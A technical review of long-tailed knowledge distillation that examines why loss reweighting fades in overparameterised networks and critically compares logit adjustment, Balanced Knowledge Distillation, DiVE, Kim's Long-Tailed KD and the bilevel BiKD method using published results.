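Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data. Real networks can often fit their whole training set, and a weight that multiplies the loss may then stop having any effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how often the network predicted "dog" early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 epochs. When Byrd and Lipton instead made one class rare and weighted the loss to compensate, the network still favoured the common class.

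The cause is the shape of cross-entropy. For a correctly classified image whose correct score leads by a margin $m$, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 100 is therefore equivalent to shortening the margin by 4.6, which has a large effect when margins are around 5. But once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, and a shift of 4.6 has little effect when margins reach the hundreds.

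*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses this fading formally. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, including weights that rise with an example's current loss. For linear models with more parameters than examples, and for very wide networks trained with squared loss, it proves that long training leads to essentially the same model with or without such weights, provided the weights settle at positive values. Making the weights adaptive therefore does not by itself prevent the fading. Penalising large parameters changes this result only if the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

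Two later papers narrow the objection. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 and the common from the rare by step 150, but it separated the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. The weights changed the order of learning, so they help most when training stops early. Ordinary training may well stop early enough. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on BERT, a language model, took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

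The other paper concerns models too small to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a network, with $d$ features and $n$ examples. For squared loss and two classes with bell-shaped feature distributions, the weight that equalises the two error rates is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d}{n}$$

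where $\pi_+$ is the rare class's prior and $\pi_-$ the common one's. With priors of 0.1 and 0.9 and unlimited data, $\rho$ is the familiar 9. With 512 features it rises to 17 for 5,120 examples and 33 for about 3,400. At 2,560 examples or fewer, no weight equalises the errors. Class sizes alone can thus give far too small a weight even when weighting works.

### Margins instead of multipliers

Because multipliers fade, many researchers build the correction into the scores. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, offer two versions. One subtracts the logarithm of the class prior from each score after training. The other adds it during training:

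$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y + \log \pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + \log \pi_j}}$$

With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more to the head class's logit than to the tail class's during training. As in AdaMargin, the model learns to offset this difference by raising the tail class's logit relative to the head class's, and the tail class keeps that advantage when the added terms are removed at test time. Wang and colleagues use a loss of this type for their balanced and worst-class students.

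However, a bonus of 2.2 is also negligible beside a margin in the hundreds. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, both class weights and added constants lose their effect in the limit. Only multiplying the scores by a class-specific factor changes the final boundary. They also found that these factors can harm the rare class early in training, so they combine the factors with added constants, which help at that stage.

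### Does the objection apply to soft targets?

These results on fading weights all concern training on the original labels or numerical values. Training on soft targets behaves differently. For a target of 0.7 and 0.3, cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.611, the value it takes when the student's probabilities equal the target. Scaling up the scores beyond that point raises the loss, so they settle at finite values, and whether a weight has a lasting effect depends on what it multiplies. The table covers a fox image to which the teacher gives 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox, with a student flexible enough to minimise the loss on every image.

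| Weighting | Student's final probability for fox |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| The image's whole soft loss counts nine times | 0.30 |
| The fox term within the soft loss counts nine times | 0.79 |
| The hard label and the soft target count equally | 0.65 |

If the student can minimize the loss on every image, weighting whole images doesn't change the final student, because multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. Weighting the class terms within the loss, or changing the balance between the hard and soft losses, changes the target the student learns, so the effect remains however well the student fits.

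Wang and colleagues prove that, with a class cost $c_y$, the weighted cross-entropy and the margin loss lead to the same ideal student, whose scores are $\log(c_y\, p_y)$ plus a constant for each image, and that extra weights on whole images make no difference. Yet they justify the margin loss by arguing that a student can reach zero loss whatever the outer weights are. That is true of hard labels, but cross-entropy against a soft target can't reach zero. The margin loss may still train better, but their lemma doesn't show that it does.

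Class weights change the soft target less as the teacher becomes more certain. If the teacher gives fox a probability of 0.0001 on a dog image, a class weight of nine raises it only to 0.0009, and the target is still almost a hard label. A higher temperature counteracts this. Weights on whole images can also matter when the student is too small to match every target, because they influence where it makes its errors.

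### Teaching from the student's errors

Class weights change what the student imitates, but the new target still depends only on the teacher's output, so they don't correct the error on image B in the first table. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) argues that temperature, confidence filters and weighting all try to soften a teacher's bias but "do not alter the underlying imitation objective". Taken literally, that is too strong for class weights, because they do change the target.

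Their alternative uses the teacher to predict the student's errors instead of the answers. The procedure starts with any student and measures its errors on labelled examples. It then trains a model of the teacher's type to predict those errors from the inputs. Next, it subtracts a multiple of the predicted errors from the student's outputs and refits the student to the result. These steps repeat until the student stops changing.

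Suppose a teacher recovers only half of any pattern, and the true value is 1. A student that copies it learns 0.5 and stays there. With the new procedure, a student that starts at 0 has an error of −1, which the teacher estimates as −0.5, so the student moves to 0.5. The next error is −0.5, the estimate is −0.25, and the student moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. A teacher that missed the pattern completely would estimate every error as zero, and the student would never move.

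The main theorem proves such a gap for regression with squared loss. Teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves and shrinks them towards zero, but only the student's shrinkage can be adjusted. Yamamoto and Wainwright construct a family of problems in which the new student's error falls at the best rate any method could achieve as labelled data grow. In one case the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, so a hundred times as many examples cut the error about 22-fold. They also show that, for some true function, the student that copies the teacher has a constant error at every sample size, however well it is tuned.

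They also tested classification on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, using deliberately weak teachers and increasingly corrupted images. Copying the teacher gave slightly lower cross-entropy than the new method when corruption was mild, but the new method did better when it was severe. The experiment did not focus on rare classes, and the reported measure was an average over all images.

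The theory allows the test inputs to differ from the training inputs, but it assumes that the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Moving from long-tailed data to a balanced test set breaks this assumption, since the ideal tail probability for image B rises from 0.30 to 0.79. At best, the method would raise the student's tail probability from 0.02 to 0.30, and a class weight would still have to raise it to 0.79. The two corrections address different errors and could in principle work together.

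The first of those steps requires labelled examples, and rare classes have few. The theorem's error shrinks as $n$ grows, but a tail class may have only five images from which the teacher could learn the student's errors. If the student had already memorised those images, its errors on them would be close to zero and the teacher would have almost nothing to correct.

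## How well do fixed weights correct the bias?

Fixed weights, which follow a rule chosen before training starts, have raised students' accuracy on rare classes by ten points or more on several benchmarks, though accuracy on common classes often falls by a few points. The teacher's contribution to the gain is less clear, because students trained without a teacher sometimes do nearly as well with similar weights.

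### Balanced Knowledge Distillation

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues introduced Balanced Knowledge Distillation, which leaves the hard loss as it is and weights the classes inside the soft loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + T^2 \sum_i \omega_i\, p_i \log \frac{\omega_i\, p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{\,n_i}}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training images in class $i$, $\beta$ is 0.9999, and the soft loss uses a temperature of 2. The products $\omega_i\, p_i$ are scaled to sum to 1 on each image.

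The weight is one divided by the "effective number" of images in the class. Cui and colleagues devised this count because a new image of a class partly repeats what earlier ones showed. With this $\beta$, 5,000 images count as 3,935, 500 count as 488, and 5 count as 5. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, the rarest class gets 98 times the weight of the most common one, close to the 100 times that dividing by class size would give.

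Suppose there are 500 dogs and 5 foxes, and the teacher gives a picture of a dog 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for fox. The weights turn this into a soft target of 0.33 for dog and 0.67 for fox. At temperature 1, the hard label and the soft target count equally, so the combined target is 0.67 for dog and 0.33 for fox. This still favors dog, but it gives fox much more probability than the teacher did. Because the weights change the target itself, their effect should last even if the student fits its training images closely.

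Scaling the products affects training, although Zhang and colleagues write that it doesn't. It gives every picture the same weight in the soft loss, so only the targets change. Without scaling, a picture to which the teacher gives 0.9 for fox and 0.1 for dog would have about 30 times as much weight as the dog picture above.

### Why leave the hard loss unweighted?

Zhang and colleagues leave the hard loss unweighted to protect the network's general features, and rely on the soft loss to help the rare classes. They argue against the more obvious approach of weighting the hard loss by looking at its gradients. For an image of class $t$, the weighted hard loss has the gradient $\omega_t(q_t - 1)$ on the correct score and $\omega_t\, q_k$ on any other score $k$. A dog picture pushes the dog score up with a weight of 0.002, while a fox picture pushes it down with a weight of 0.2, as do pictures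 of other rare classes. In their view, this imbalance overwhelms the common classes, which supply most of the variety from which a network learns general features.

The argument leaves out the number of images in each class. The 500 dog images have a total weight of about 1, and so do the five fox images, so the pushes are in the same proportion as on a balanced dataset, where networks learn good features. A more likely problem is that much of the loss depends on very few images. The twenty smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT hold 1.4 per cent of the training images, but class weights give them about 20 per cent of the total weight.

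The experiments support leaving the hard loss unweighted. The table gives percentage accuracy for classes grouped by number of training images, with the common cut-offs of 100 and 20.

| Dataset | Training | Head | Medium | Tail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018 | No teacher | 72.2 | 63.1 | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| | No teacher, weighted hard loss | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| | Balanced Knowledge Distillation | 67.1 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
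| Places-LT | No teacher | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 |
| | No teacher, weighted hard loss | 36.5 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| | Balanced Knowledge Distillation | 41.9 | 39.1 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | No teacher | 56.9 | 25.4 | 3.6 | 34.6 |
| | No teacher, weighted hard loss | 39.6 | 32.7 | 16.8 | 33.2 |
| | Balanced Knowledge Distillation | 54.6 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 41.6 |

On iNaturalist, weighting the hard loss lowered accuracy even on the tail classes it was meant to help, as would be expected if the weighting damaged the features. Balanced Knowledge Distillation raised tail accuracy by 10 to 22 points on the three datasets, but head accuracy fell by 5.1 points on iNaturalist, 3.8 on Places-LT and 2.3 on ImageNet-LT. Compared with ordinary distillation, the drop on ImageNet-LT was 4.2 points. Some drop is unsurprising, since the method trains the student to give rare classes some probability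 on many images of common classes.

A weighted hard loss is a weak baseline, though. Zhang and colleagues also list a method that needs no teacher. It trains a network normally and then retrains only the last layer, sampling every class equally often. On ImageNet-LT, it matched Balanced Knowledge Distillation overall, with 41.2 per cent accuracy, and beat it on rare classes, with 22.8 per cent. On Places-LT, it was 1.7 points behind overall and 5.1 points behind on rare classes.

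The teacher made more difference on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. Plain training reached 38.32 per cent accuracy, ordinary distillation 40.36, logit adjustment without a teacher 42.01, and Balanced Knowledge Distillation 45.00. Balanced Knowledge Distillation's gain of 6.7 points over plain training is slightly more than the other two gains combined (5.7 points), so the benefits of a teacher and of rebalancing seem to add up here.

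All these experiments used self-distillation, but in 2026 Nguyen and colleagues re-ran the method with a smaller student. At an imbalance factor of 100, it reached 77.73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.07 on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.11 and 42.91 for ordinary distillation. The students slightly outperformed their teachers, which scored 77.23 and 45.88. The weights that Nguyen and colleagues learned for each sample did better still in some settings. On balanced CIFAR-10, all the class weights are equal, so the method differs from ordinary distillation only in its mix of hard and soft loss. It scored 92.58 per cent there and ordinary distillation scored 93.15, so changing the mix and rerunning the training can move accuracy by about half a point.

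### Flatter targets

DiVE ("distilling virtual examples"), a method by He and colleagues, flattens the teacher's probabilities and uses no class weights in the soft loss. They add up the teacher's virtual examples for each class over the training set at several temperatures, then choose a temperature at which tail classes have slightly more on average than head classes. To avoid very high temperatures, they can also take the square root of each of the teacher's probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature for the teacher alone.

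Flattening the teacher's predictions evens out the class totals because the many head-class images each give some probability to the rare classes. Suppose a flattened teacher gives every image in CIFAR-100-LT a probability of 0.5 for the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other 99. The rarest class gets 2.5 virtual examples from its own five images and about 55 from images of other classes. The most common class gets 250 from its own images and about 52 from images of other classes. The ratio between the two classes' totals falls from 100 to about 5.

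DiVE also uses a corrected teacher. Both the teacher's training loss and the student's hard loss add the logarithm of each class's size to its score, as in logit adjustment. The teacher and student have the same architecture, so the results by group separate the teacher's contribution from that of distillation.

| Dataset | Model | Head (%) | Medium (%) | Tail (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
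| ImageNet-LT | Plain training | 65.02 | 37.07 | 8.07 | 43.89 |
| | Corrected teacher | 60.92 | 47.97 | 29.79 | 50.48 |
| | DiVE student | 64.06 | 50.41 | 31.46 | 53.10 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Plain training | 73.08 | 63.74 | 58.41 | 62.60 |
| | Corrected teacher | 65.20 | 65.38 | 65.38 | 65.35 |
| | DiVE student | 70.63 | 70.01 | 67.58 | 69.13 |

On ImageNet-LT, the teacher's corrected loss accounts for 21.7 of the 23.4 points gained on the tail classes. Distillation added the other 1.7 points and raised the head classes by 3.1, so it mostly recovered what the head classes had lost through the correction. The pattern on iNaturalist is similar, and the final drop on head classes, 2.5 points, is about half that of Balanced Knowledge Distillation.

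He and colleagues credit the flatter totals for DiVE's success, but their ablation is ambiguous. With students trained on soft targets alone, flattening added 1.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 10, 2.6 at 50 and 1.3 at 100. If flattening worked mainly by correcting imbalance, the gain should be largest at 100. Some of the gain may come from the higher temperature magnifying the teacher's small probabilities, which can help a student on any data.

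### Weights for unusual images

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Dealing with Sample-wise Long-tail Problem*, weight whole images instead of classes. By "tail" they mean images that look unlike the others, whatever their class. For each image in a batch, they average the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the teacher's features for that image and for every image in the batch, then multiply the image's soft loss by

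$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, an image whose average similarity is 0.2 lower than another's gets 22 per cent more weight.

The image-classification tests used only balanced datasets. The weights improved ordinary distillation by 0.5 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 and 0.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the least typical quarter of the test images gained about 1.2 points, while the most typical quarter gained almost nothing.

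A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation that the weights help by favoring less typical images. When Yu and colleagues reversed the weights to favor typical images, the students still beat ordinary distillation. For one pair of networks, accuracy was 74.83 per cent with ordinary distillation, 75.59 with reversed weights and 76.05 with the intended weights. For another pair, the figures were 67.37, 67.78 and 68.53. The figures for ordinary distillation are identical to those in an earlier paper, *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022), so Yu and colleagues probably copied them, and a difference in training could account for some of the gain. They also tuned $\tau$ separately for each experiment, and accuracy varied across six values of $\tau$ by 0.5 points for the first pair and 0.65 for the second.

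On long-tailed data, an image of a fox would often be the only fox image in its batch, which would tend to lower its average similarity and raise its weight. So the method might help rare classes, but these experiments don't test that.

### Long-Tailed Knowledge Distillation

The most recent fixed rule is Kim's Long-Tailed Knowledge Distillation, which corrects the two parts of the KL divergence separately:

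$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, Q) + \beta \sum_g \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_g \,\|\, \tilde q_g)$$

As before, $Q$ holds the student's totals for the head, medium and tail groups, and $\tilde p_g$ and $\tilde q_g$ describe how teacher and student divide each group's total among its classes. $\hat P$ is a corrected version of the teacher's group totals. (Both KL terms also have the usual factor of $T^2$.)

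To get $\hat P$, Kim first adds up the teacher's group totals over a batch, then divides the mean of the three batch totals by each one to get a scaling factor for each group. Kim multiplies every image's group totals by these factors and rescales them to add up to 1. The measured batch totals of 27.88, 19.28 and 16.83 have a mean of 21.33, so the factors are 0.77 for head, 1.11 for medium and 1.27 for tail. For the fox picture from the earlier example, this changes the teacher's totals from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.61, 0.25 and 0.14.

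This correction is mild. The student in that example gave the tail group 0.20, so the cross-group term still pushes its fox score down, but with a force of 0.03 instead of 0.05. The within-group terms change much more. Kim gives all three a weight of 1 instead of the teacher's group totals, so the upward force on the fox score grows from 0.03 to 0.30. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the fox score now rises.

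Kim's method divides the classes into three groups, which leaves some imbalance uncorrected. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, class sizes in the tail group range from 22 images down to 5, and the method does not correct for these differences. If every class were its own group, the within-group terms would vanish, leaving an ordinary soft loss with rescaled class probabilities. This would resemble Balanced Knowledge Distillation, except that the weights would come from the batch.

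### Kim's results

The table shows Kim's results on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, with a ResNet32×4 teacher and a ResNet8×4 student. The column for the other 67 classes is calculated from the tail and overall figures. ReviewKD matches the networks' internal features.

| Model | Tail (%) | Other classes (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 15.28 | 60.2 | 45.35 |
| Student, no teacher | 13.38 | 56.8 | 42.48 |
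| Ordinary distillation | 11.43 | 60.8 | 44.50 |
| Decoupled Knowledge Distillation | 13.25 | 62.3 | 46.11 |
| ReviewKD | 15.09 | 61.1 | 45.91 |
| Long-Tailed Knowledge Distillation | 27.21 | 62.8 | 51.08 |

Tail accuracy was 12 points higher than both the next best method's and the teacher's. This gain did not lower accuracy on the other classes, at least on average. Across eight pairs of networks at this imbalance factor, the lead in tail accuracy over the next best method ranged from 5.9 to 12.1 points.

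The gains were smaller elsewhere. On TinyImageNet-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, the lead on tail classes was between 1.4 and 4.4 points, and the best student got only 12.85 per cent of tail images right. On Kim's mildly imbalanced versions of ImageNet-LT, the lead was 1.1 to 3.2 points on tail classes and at most 0.65 points overall.

Researchers had designed all the rival methods in these comparisons for balanced data. Kim mentions Balanced Knowledge Distillation but sets it apart because its students are as large as their teachers. Nguyen and colleagues' rerun of that method allows a rough comparison with Kim's results, since they used the same two networks and dataset, and their student scored almost the same as Kim's without a teacher, at 42.42 per cent. Balanced Knowledge Distillation raised that score by 3.7 points, while Kim's method raised its own baseline by 8.6. Part of the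 difference may come from the length of training, since Kim trained for 240 epochs and Nguyen and colleagues for 120.

In a supplement, Kim adds the most important comparison, with students that use logit adjustment. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100. WRN-40-2 is a wide variant of ResNet.

| Student (teacher) | No teacher | No teacher, adjusted | Ordinary distillation | Ordinary distillation, adjusted | Kim's method |
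|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 (ResNet32×4) | 42.48 | 48.36 | 44.50 | 44.94 | 51.08 |
| VGG8 (VGG13) | 40.70 | 45.46 | 43.56 | 44.42 | 47.66 |
| ShuffleNetV1 (WRN-40-2) | 36.21 | 39.23 | 42.56 | 42.76 | 48.60 |
| MobileNetV2 (ResNet-50) | 27.56 | 31.17 | 36.17 | 36.01 | 42.45 |

For ResNet8×4, logit adjustment without any teacher beat every rival distillation method in the previous table, and it accounts for 5.9 of the 8.6 points that Kim's method gained. The result for VGG8 is similar. Adding ordinary distillation to logit adjustment made these two students worse, by 3.4 and 1.0 points, presumably because the biased soft targets undid part of the adjustment. The gains of the two weaker students depended much more on the teacher. For ShuffleNetV1, logit adjustment accounts for only 3.0 of the 12.4 points gained.

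### Does a heavier soft loss explain the gains?

Kim's method also gives the teacher far more weight than usual. The hard loss has a weight of 1, while at the best setting, $\alpha = \beta = 6$, the cross-group term has a weight of 6 and the three within-group terms have a total weight of 18. When the ordinary KL divergence is split in the same way, the cross-group weight and the total within-group weight are both 1. Kim does not report the mixing weight for the ordinary distillation baseline, so that student may simply have learned less from its teacher.

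*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* also uses large weights, and its results on balanced CIFAR-100 show that a heavier soft loss can help even when there is no imbalance to correct. It puts one weight on the split of probability between the correct class and all the others, and a second on how the rest of the probability divides among the wrong classes. For ResNet32×4 and ResNet8×4, the best weights were 1 and 8. Raising the second from 1 to 8 lifted accuracy from 74.79 to 76.32 per cent.

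That doesn't explain the tail results, however. If Kim kept the published weights for this baseline, its soft loss was also heavily weighted, yet it reached only 13.25 per cent on the tail. Kim's method scored 14 points higher than the baseline on the tail and about half a point higher on the other classes.

Kim also varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at an imbalance factor of 20. Tail accuracy was 36.81 per cent with ordinary distillation, 48.04 per cent with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and 49.70 per cent with both weights at 6. The larger weights helped overall accuracy more, which rose from 61.45 to 62.54 per cent as $\beta$ went from 1 to 6 with $\alpha$ at 6. The test accuracy in the main results is also 62.54 per cent, so Kim apparently chose the weights using the test images. However, the choice of weights makes too little difference to account for the gains.

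### Which part of Kim's method does the work?

Kim writes that each of the two corrections improves both tail and overall accuracy on its own. The ablation results on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 20 contradict this for the cross-group correction. Each cell gives tail accuracy, then overall accuracy, in per cent.

| Student (teacher) | Ordinary distillation | Cross-group only | Within-group only | Both |
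|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8×4 (ResNet32×4) | 36.81 / 57.41 | 40.51 / 56.55 | 42.34 / 59.78 | 49.70 / 62.54 |
| ShuffleNetV1 (ResNet32×4) | 36.13 / 55.03 | 30.68 / 48.81 | 39.10 / 56.84 | 45.94 / 59.62 |
| VGG8 (VGG13) | 37.29 / 56.13 | 37.26 / 53.70 | 38.54 / 56.83 | 45.77 / 58.86 |
| MobileNetV2 (VGG13) | 29.05 / 47.69 | 23.97 / 40.30 | 31.99 / 49.20 | 38.33 / 52.03 |
| WRN-40-1 (WRN-40-2) | 35.63 / 56.71 | 35.23 / 54.35 | 39.67 / 58.11 | 45.74 / 59.91 |
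| ShuffleNetV1 (WRN-40-2) | 38.30 / 56.61 | 32.44 / 49.91 | 40.45 / 57.65 | 48.42 / 60.94 |

Used alone, the cross-group part lowered overall accuracy in all six pairs, by up to 7.4 points, and lowered tail accuracy in five. Kim reports that the parts improved tail accuracy by 7.36 and 9.19 points for ResNet8×4, but each figure comes from adding one part to a student that already has the other.

A student trained with the cross-group part alone gets only three numbers per image from its teacher, and they don't indicate whether a fox looks more like a lynx or a badger. Ordinary distillation includes that information, so the drop reflects both the benefit of the correction and the loss of most of the soft target. It doesn't show that correcting the group totals is harmful. Compared with students that had no teacher, the cross-group part helped in every pair, by 0.8 to 3.5 points on the tail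 and 0.1 to 1.7 overall.

Kim also ran a fairer test, in which both students learned from group totals alone and only one student's totals were corrected. The correction added 0.55 to 2.2 points on the tail and 0 to 0.8 points overall. Equal within-group weights alone beat ordinary distillation in all six pairs, by 1.3 to 5.5 points on the tail.

Neither correction alone looks large enough to explain the full method's gain of 8 to 13 points in tail accuracy over ordinary distillation. Adding the corrected cross-group part to the within-group part raised tail accuracy by 6 to 8 points, but the students trained without it received no group totals from the teacher, so some of that gain may come from having the totals at all. Kim's ablations do not include a student with equal within-group weights and uncorrected group totals, which would show how much the rescaling contributes.

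## Can weights learned for each sample correct the bias?

The weights in Balanced Knowledge Distillation and in Kim's method apply to whole classes or groups of classes. Other methods learn weights for each training image by testing whether changing the weights would improve the student on a small balanced validation set. In 2026 the latest of these methods, BiKD, beat ordinary distillation on long-tailed data by 1.4 to 5.8 points. But its lead over Balanced Knowledge Distillation disappeared as the imbalance grew, and at an imbalance factor of 100 BiKD matched that method on one dataset and did worse on the other. BiKD also used extra balanced images that the methods it was compared with may not have had, so the learned weights may explain only part of its gain.

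### Learning weights from validation images

Researchers first used learned weights outside distillation, to cope with flawed training sets. Many older methods set an example's weight by its loss, but Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that these methods contradict each other. Methods for imbalanced classes give high-loss examples more weight because they probably belong to rare classes, while methods for noisy labels give them less because their labels are probably wrong. Ren and colleagues argue that a method needs a few clean, balanced examples to determine which kind of bias is present.

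Ren and colleagues' method tests every training example against a small validation set. If following the example's gradient would also lower the validation loss, the example gets a weight proportional to the improvement. Otherwise its weight is zero. This roughly triples the training time. They tried the method on 5,000 images of handwritten 4s and 9s. At an imbalance factor of 200, when about 25 of the images were 4s, the error rate rose by only about 2 points, while standard remedies such as weighting by class size did much worse. The validation set was 10 images taken from the training set, so the method had no extra data.

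Ren and colleagues compute the weights afresh for each batch. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) instead train a small network to turn an example's loss into a weight, which makes the weights steadier. How the weight varied with the loss depended on what was wrong with the data. The weight rose with the loss when classes were imbalanced and fell when labels were wrong. On a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from shopping websites, the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased.

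Peng Lu and collaborators brought the idea to distillation in 2021 with RW-KD, which learns a separate mixing weight $\alpha$ for each example. According to *Less or More From Teacher* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), RW-KD uses the same information as Zhou and colleagues' formula (how well the teacher and the student each do on the example) but learns how to set the weight from it.

### How BiKD works

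BiKD, short for bilevel knowledge distillation, extends this approach to long-tailed data. "Bilevel" means that one optimisation sits inside another: the inner one trains the student with given weights, and the outer one looks for weights that produce a good student. Nguyen and colleagues replace the single mixing weight with two weights per image:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\, w_i^{\text{hard}}\, L_{\text{hard}}(x_i) + w_i^{\text{soft}}\, L_{\text{soft}}(x_i) \Big]$$

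A small weight network produces both of them, and it learns alongside the student:

1. For each image in a training batch, the weight network takes two numbers as input, the teacher's cross-entropy with the label and the student's. It outputs a hard weight and a soft weight, each between 0 and 1.
2. A temporary copy of the student takes one training step with these weights.
3. The copy's hard loss on a batch of balanced validation images measures how good the step was. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weight network's parameters gives the direction in which to change them.
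4. After every $k$ batches, the algorithm adds up the gradients from step 3 and adjusts the weight network. Nguyen and colleagues use $k = 5$.
5. The real student takes its own training step on every batch, with freshly computed weights.

BiKD's two weights don't have to add up to 1, so it can move the student's target for a fox picture towards the label or the teacher, and also make that picture count more than a dog picture. A method with a single mixing weight can only move the target, because every image has the same total weight, $\alpha + (1-\alpha) = 1$.

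Nguyen and colleagues present the $k$ steps as a better estimate of how the weights affect the trained student, and report that $k = 5$ gave the best accuracy in all their CIFAR-100-LT settings. With $k = 1$, the procedure is the same as in the earlier methods. However, their derivation treats the student's state at each step as independent of the weights used before it, so with $k = 5$ BiKD adds up five separate one-step estimates. This should reduce noise, but it still leaves out any effect a weight has beyond the next step. That could matter, since Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights can be strong early in training and gone by the end.

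### Why a weight rises or falls

Let $g$ be the gradient of one loss term on one training image with respect to the student's parameters $\theta$, and let $w$ be its weight. With step size $\eta$, this term moves the copy's parameters by $-\eta\, w\, g$. If $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss after the step, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w} = -\eta\;\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$$

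The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients from the training image and the validation set point in broadly the same direction. A higher weight then lowers the validation loss, so the outer optimisation raises $w$. The outer optimisation lowers $w$ when the dot product is negative.

Suppose the student has only two adjustable numbers, a constant added to the dog score and one added to the fox score. The validation set is half dogs and half foxes, but the student gives dog an average probability of 0.7. The validation gradient is then $0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2$ for dog and $-0.2$ for fox, so the dog score should fall and the fox score should rise. On a training picture of a fox, the student gives dog a probability of 0.6 and fox 0.4, and the teacher gives 0.8 and 0.2. On a training picture of a dog, the student gives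 dog 0.9 and fox 0.1, and the teacher gives 0.98 and 0.02. At temperature 1, the agreement is as follows.

| Loss term | Gradient (dog, fox) | Dot product with (+0.2, −0.2) | Pressure on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox picture, hard | +0.60, −0.60 | +0.240 | up |
| Fox picture, soft | −0.20, +0.20 | −0.080 | down |
| Dog picture, hard | −0.10, +0.10 | −0.040 | down |
| Dog picture, soft | −0.08, +0.08 | −0.032 | down |

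Only the hard loss on the fox picture should get more weight. The teacher is more biased towards dogs than the student is, so its soft target for the fox picture pushes the student towards dogs. On this evidence, the rule weights the losses as a method for biased teachers should, without anyone specifying which class is rare.

Sample weights also can't change the balance of classes inside the teacher's soft target, as class weights can. For the dog picture, any mix of the label and the teacher's prediction gives fox a target between 0 and 0.02. Balanced Knowledge Distillation can raise that target to about a third by reweighting the classes inside the soft target. BiKD can correct a prior skew in the teacher only by relying more on the labels and by making rare-class images count more overall. Making those images count more loses its effect if the student can fit every target exactly, although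 a small student may not be able to.

### Rare, mislabelled or just difficult?

BiKD uses the dot products to train a network that sets the weights. The network's only inputs are the two losses, so any two images with the same pair of losses get the same weights. The fox picture in the example has a teacher loss of 1.61 and a student loss of 0.92. A dog picture mislabelled as a fox could have the same losses if each model gave it the same probabilities as the fox picture. The fox picture needs a high hard weight, while the mislabelled dog needs a low one and would benefit from a high soft weight. The network can only produce a compromise between them. An unusual picture of a common class raises the same problem, since its losses may match those of a rare-class picture.

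Ren and colleagues' original method is better suited to this task. They show that, within a layer, the agreement between a training image and a validation image depends on how similar the layer's representations of them are and how similarly the two images would change the student. A mislabelled dog image resembles the validation dogs but would change the student in the opposite direction, so its weight falls. A real fox image resembles the validation foxes and would change the student in the same direction as they do. Reducing each image to its losses makes the weights steadier, but it discards the information that separates these two cases.

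If the teacher has memorised its training images, its loss is close to zero on all of them, so nearly all the information about which images belong to rare classes has to come from the student's loss.

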